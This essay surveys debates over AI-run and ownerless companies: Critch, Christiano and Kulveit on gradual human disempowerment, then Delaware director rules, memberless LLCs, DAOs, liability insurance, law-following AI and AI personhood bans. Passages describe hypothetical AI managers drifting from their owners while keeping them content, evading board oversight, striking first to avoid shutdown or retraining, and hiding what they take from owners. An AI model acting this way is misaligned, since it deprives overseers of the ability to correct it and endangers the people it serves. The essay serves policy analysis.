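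People keep getting cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. The boards still exist but can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they rely on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

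In Critch's other versions of the story, engineers are automated before managers, or banks automate to keep up, but the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Fixing one company's AI would not stop it, because the pressure to produce would remain. Critch therefore wants ways for companies and countries to agree to compete less fiercely.

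In the discussion below the post, Christiano asked how the shareholders end up with nothing. He argued that a trustworthy AI chief executive could build as many factories as its competitors, still hand over the proceeds when the owners asked, and tell the board if it saw a disaster coming. Critch answered that regular board meetings would make the company sluggish, because one slow human step can take away most of a firm's speed. He expected each board to tell its AI to stop checking in, while wishing that the other boards would not do the same. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is not trustworthy, and that the purpose of alignment research is to prevent this.

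Christiano has the stronger argument here. A board that stops approving every decision can still read a quarterly report, which slows the firm very little if it keeps working in the meantime. Critch's scenario depends on the AI drifting in ways the report wouldn't reveal, which is close to Christiano's own worry about measures that stop working.

They also disagreed about how expensive it is to look after people. Critch thinks that firms interested only in growth would outcompete firms that also serve human purposes. Christiano thinks this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99 percent of their income, and one owner reinvests only 95 percent. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. If everyone earns the same return on what they reinvest, the share falls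 by only about a third. But the calculation assumes nobody takes the owner's property by force, and Christiano thinks war moves wealth much faster than differences in saving.

In the discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a few governments have the power to stop companies that threaten everyone's lives. These governments would have strong reason to act if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them, he said, and there are few enough of them to make a deal with one another. He added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. Critch was less confident that countries would restrain themselves, and estimated at least a 10 percent chance that they would race each other into human extinction this century.

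### An economy that doesn't need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies serve people largely because they need people as workers and customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People mostly spend what they earn by working. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

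One argument is that four pressures push firms to adopt AI. AI-run firms avoid the delays of human oversight, and they can copy their workers. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security for people but not for AI. Finally, the expectation of automation discourages people from learning skills and firms from teaching them, which makes AI more necessary later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that firms would replace managers through many small decisions that each save time or money.

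Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, shares or government payments keep people rich, and may make them richer, but people direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supplying people is no longer profitable. The retired humans in Hanson's scenario, who own a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy, would be disempowered only in the relative sense.

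The 60 percent figure shows how much people now depend on wages, but it doesn't show who would control the economy without them. The same problem affects a formal model in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), which defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income:

Pₕ = wₕLₕ / (wₕLₕ + wₐLₐ)

Here w is the wage and L the amount of labour, for humans (h) and for AI (a). If AI labour earns nine times as much as human labour, human power is 10 percent, and it falls to zero when AI does everything. But someone receives the income from AI labour, and if every citizen owned an equal share of the AI, everyone could live well even as this measure fell to zero. The model therefore better supports the conclusion that power would move from workers to owners than the conclusion that people as a whole would lose it.

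In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need, and that power might end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. His main objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that he sees little reason why those people should lose power too, unless their AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what their users intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people would keep handing over power voluntarily until AI controlled the future, even if each AI did what its user wanted. He doubts that humanity would survive that for long.

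A defender of the paper illustrated this view with two competing groups that both use AI. One group asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing, on condition that people stay in charge. The defender expected the first group to win and its members to lose power to their own AI. A critic asked why only one group could survive. If keeping people in charge is only a small disadvantage, the critic argued, the cautious group would survive but be somewhat poorer. The critic also expected self-interest to protect owners, because shareholders and directors want to keep their power and would ask an AI for advice before giving it up. The defender replied that even today, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they are supposed to lead.

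How much this matters depends partly on how much warning people get, and the process might not be gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model of firms that can employ people, machines or both. In the model, mixed firms gradually replace their staff as AI improves. But if the economy has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can suddenly wipe out the all-human firms. AI progress might also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption.

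### What it would take to stay an owner

In interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, Shulman described an economy in which AI and robots do nearly all the work, including building more AI and robots, so that output grows extremely fast. Human labour would be worth little by comparison. But people could still own the machines, the land and the companies, and governments could tax the output to support those who owned little. This only works if the AI systems do what their owners and the law require, and if people keep control of governments, since anyone who commanded an AI-run army could take everyone else's property.

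Under these conditions, people could remain owners without understanding much about the firms they owned, as pensioners do now. But there might be very few owners, and someone who has no savings when wages collapse wouldn't be one of them. A common suggestion is that everyone should hold index funds, which own a small part of every listed company. Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that it is hard to build an index of an economy that is changing so radically. A fund that buys every listed company would miss AI-run firms that never sold shares to the public.

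Government payments would reach everyone, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the payments would also make people dependent on the state when the state no longer depended on them. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voting does protect people, but it works best if they use it early, while they can still back it up with strikes and tax revolts. If a government waited until most citizens had lost their jobs before giving them a stake in AI, it would be asking the new owners to give up property they already had.

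### Corporations as AI, and people who welcome the change

Some writers think that people handed over control long ago. The novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AIs", and the writer Ted Chiang has argued that the AI of Silicon Valley's nightmares, which pursues one goal at any cost, behaves much like a technology company. The political theorist David Runciman makes a similar case about both states and corporations in his book *The Handover*. The comparison shows that people can live with powerful artificial bodies whose goals differ from their own, and can restrain them with laws, taxes and unions. But corporations have always depended on people. Their employees can strike, leak documents or refuse an order, and their executives need clean air like everyone else. An AI-run firm with robot workers would need none of these people, so the experience of restraining corporations is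 a weaker guide to restraining such a firm than it seems.

Others want AI and markets to advance as fast as possible, for very different reasons. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as something like an artificial intelligence building itself out of human society, and he welcomed its escape from human control. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed some of Land's language for a 2023 manifesto, but he expects faster growth to benefit people. The arguments of Christiano, Critch and Kulveit therefore challenge Andreessen, whose hopes depend on people still getting the gains, but not Land, who would see an economy of ownerless firms as a success.

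## Whether the law keeps people at the head of firms

If the law required every business to have a person at its head, an economy of ownerless firms could not arise, however good AI became at managing. An AI system lacks legal personhood, so it cannot own property, make contracts, sue or be sued, but it does business through companies, which can. Andon Labs, for example, is the legal employer of the staff its AI managers supervise. The law therefore keeps people in charge only if it requires people to control the company.

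### A board that approves everything

Most large American companies register in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. The board must manage the company or direct those who do. Directors of large companies usually meet a few times a year and leave management to executives, and this rule does not stop them from leaving it to software.

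Directors who let an AI run their company still have to oversee it. Delaware courts expect a board to set up a reporting system that would alert it to legal and business problems, and to act on the warnings. *Self-Driving Corporations?*, by the Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), explains that directors cannot delegate this duty, but that courts enforce it lightly. Directors are liable only for a failure so bad that it calls their good faith into question, such as having no reporting system at all.

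A board that approved every AI proposal unread, and had no way to learn what happened next, would probably breach this duty. The same board would probably meet the duty if it ordered an audit of the AI twice a year, read the audit and followed up any warnings, even if it never rejected a proposal. Armour and Eidenmüller think directors should do more. In their view, directors can oversee AI properly only if they understand its data and goals, and courts should be less lenient when poor oversight harms outsiders.

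Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from carefully chosen experts. The statute describes such an expert as a "person", so directors who rely directly on an AI system may not get this protection. They probably would if a human finance chief presented the AI's figures. Firms therefore have a reason to keep a few human officers, though not to let them decide much. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, describes a similar outcome, in which nearly every country still requires human directors but those directors increasingly use AI to do much or all of their work.

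Some places do not require even that. The Cayman Islands have no rule that a director must be human, according to Armour and Eidenmüller. They add that, on one reading of Delaware law, a company's charter can do away with the board. But under the statute, the board's powers then pass to whatever "person or persons" the charter names, so it is doubtful that software could take them over directly. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that an algorithm called Vital had joined its board, but Vital was legally only an observer.

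Armour and Eidenmüller expect the first companies without human directors to be subsidiaries with one narrow task. A taxi firm might put each driverless taxi into its own company, with software taking orders and sending bills. The parent firm would still own every taxi company, and its human directors would answer to shareholders for setting them up.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks American law already allows a company with no owner at all. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and write most of its rules themselves in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

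1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder gives the LLC the equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue. The software would not become a legal person, but it would hardly need to, because it would control one. The software could be as simple as a program that sells online storage, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

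The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC, because New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also expects courts to reject as absurd any reading of the law that gives software a company of its own.

Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a statute's working rules, and that several states' rules plainly provide for LLCs without members. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default deadline for adding one. A model law that Florida and Wyoming have drawn on dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as allowing the operating agreement to change that period. Even a dissolved LLC still exists while someone winds up its business, which can take years.

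Bayern has the better argument about the wording, but that may not decide a case. Legislators wrote many of these rules for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client wants one. A judge could accept a company that is waiting for its first member but refuse one that was never meant to have members. Bayern doubts that such a case would reach a judge early on. He imagines that a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and that the house is worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours find out and sue. It is hard to say what wrong the neighbours have suffered, or who should get the house.

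He also describes ways around a rule that every LLC must have members. The founder could set up two LLCs that own each other. Or the founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. The company would then have a thousand human owners, but even together they could not replace its management. A law against ownerless firms would therefore have to require owners with real power, which is much harder to check than whether a firm lists any owners.

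Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that competition between jurisdictions would keep such routes open. States and small countries earn fees by registering companies, so they have a reason to offer founders what they want. One willing state would be enough, because American courts generally decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it registered. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting this kind of reasoning. Armour and Eidenmüller also expect jurisdictions to compete by loosening their rules, at least at first, and call it naive to rely on countries to cooperate voluntarily.

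This argument is stronger for AI management than for ownerless firms. Many founders would pay to register a company that needs no human directors, but far fewer would want to give a profitable company away to its own software. The exceptions might be hobbyists, people who want to fund a cause after their death, and criminals who want nobody to be traceable. A state would therefore earn little by attracting ownerless firms. But an ownerless firm that did well could set up others without another founder having to give a company away.

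### Crypto organisations and AI wallets

An ownerless firm would also need somewhere to keep its money, and banks normally want to know which people control a company before opening an account for it. Cryptocurrency avoids this problem because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. An AI agent with the key can receive, save and spend money without any legal status.

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, extends the idea to groups. Its participants pool money in programs on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. They usually vote on how to spend the money, and the programs carry out the decision. An AI agent could vote in a DAO or manage its funds.

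These arrangements work for deals that software can complete by itself, such as swapping one digital currency for another. They work much less well for ordinary business, because a wallet cannot sue a supplier that takes its money and delivers nothing, and a landlord cannot enforce a lease against it.

People who take part in a DAO also risk being personally liable for its debts. In 2023 a federal judge in California let victims of a $55 million theft continue their suit against people who held voting tokens in the bZx DAO. The victims argued that the DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for everything the partnership owes. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. Registration gives them legal personhood and protects their members, but it also makes them companies, subject to company law.

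### Who pays for the harm

If an AI-run taxi company injures someone, the company normally has to pay. Its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested, unless a court finds that they abused the company's separate legal status. In a human-run firm, managers who break the law may also have to pay damages or go to prison, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. An AI manager has no money to lose and cannot go to prison.

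A firm with few assets therefore has little reason to prevent a disaster. Suppose an AI-run firm owns $100,000 and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year. It would not pay $20,000 a year to remove the danger, even though that would prevent five times as much expected harm. The same is true of a human-run firm with the same assets, except that its managers might worry about their own liability. An AI-run firm could undercut its competitors by taking risks at other people's expense, in addition to the savings on employment rules that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

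Armour and Eidenmüller propose that companies without human directors should pay for any unlawful harm they cause, even if they weren't careless, and should have to be insured before they can be registered. In the example, an insurer covering the full $10 million would have to charge about $100,000 a year to break even. It could charge much less if the firm removed the danger, so it would now be worth spending the $20,000 to do so. If AI managers proved safer than people, their firms would pay lower premiums, and compulsory insurance could help AI-run firms spread.

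As their main alternative, Armour and Eidenmüller consider making shareholders pay whatever the company cannot, in proportion to their shares. After the $10 million accident, the company would be $9.9 million short, and an investor with 2 percent of the shares would owe $198,000. But investors can hide behind chains of foreign companies, and an ownerless firm has no shareholders to pursue. Compulsory insurance would work for firms with or without shareholders, as long as someone checked that they had it.

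### Legal duties or legal rights for AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals tell them to, which could prevent harm that insurance only pays for afterward. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal only to their principals. An accountant told to falsify the books may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI henchman would comply. Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but no rights, so they would not need to become legal persons.

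This would restrain even an ownerless firm with no assets, because it does not depend on the threat of punishment. But developers would have to make it work reliably, and Andon Labs' 77-hour trial showed that today's models differ a lot in how honest they are. Even a well-intentioned AI could break the law without knowing it, and the office-shop agent that nearly signed the illegal onion contract probably did not know the law. An AI-run firm that obeyed every law could also still outcompete all the human-run ones.

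Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights instead. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider advanced AI with goals that conflict with people's. If such an AI has no rights, people can switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to strike first. People know this, so they have a reason to strike first too. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

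Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue would change these incentives. People and AI systems could then make many small trades and trust the courts to enforce them. Over time, each side would lose more by ending the trade than it could gain from a fight. Alexander and Caviola (2026) add in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that courts could punish an AI system that had its own goals and property, for instance by cutting off its access to computing power.

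They also give the main objection, that AI systems could use these rights to build up wealth and political power at everyone else's expense. They note that a powerful enough AI might do so even without them. Still, property rights would make it much easier, because an AI manager could save openly instead of hiding what it took from its owner, and its savings could grow for as long as it kept running.

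The peace would also depend on people having something to sell. Even an AI that is better at everything can gain by leaving people the work where its advantage is smallest. This principle, called comparative advantage, shows that some trade would be worthwhile, but not that people could live on what they earned from it. The proposal might therefore prevent a war with AI while speeding up the loss of human economic power.

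### Personhood bans and separate markets

The best-known official proposal for AI personhood came from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it could let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

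American states have moved in the opposite direction. Alexander and Caviola report that by September 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had banned AI personhood, and that legislators had introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, and that a court challenge to Utah's law is pending. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator is preparing a bill to stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability.

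These bans change little for AI-run firms, because AI systems already lacked legal personhood. Alexander and Caviola point out that the four laws do not address whether a company, which is a legal person, can be run by something that is not one. Ohio's House Bill 469 does address this, and would stop AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and from owning property. The Missouri House of Representatives has a similar bill.

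Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in the spring. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state would probably not regulate AI this year. If the bill did pass, a firm could give the title of manager to someone who only followed the AI's instructions, and a court would have to decide whether the person or the AI was really serving as manager.

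Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested controlling the market instead of the firm. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues ask how freely money and goods should pass between markets of AI agents and the human economy. They expect a vast AI economy to emerge with few barriers between it and the human one, unless someone plans otherwise. Barriers could keep a crash among trading agents from wiping out people's savings. But they would do little about competition between AI-run and human-run firms, because a firm that sells chairs or taxi rides to people has to operate in the human economy.

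A human owner who wants AI to run a company faces few legal obstacles today. In Delaware, the owner needs human directors, a reporting system and perhaps a few human officers to sign documents. An ownerless firm needs a founder willing to give up the profits, and it has to rely on a disputed reading of LLC law. It also needs either a bank that does few checks on its customers or a business that can run on cryptocurrency. Bills like Ohio's would also stop AI from holding property in its own name.

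The rule that directors must be human protects owners more than it preserves human management. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove the directors without giving a reason, and the new directors can replace the AI running the firm.
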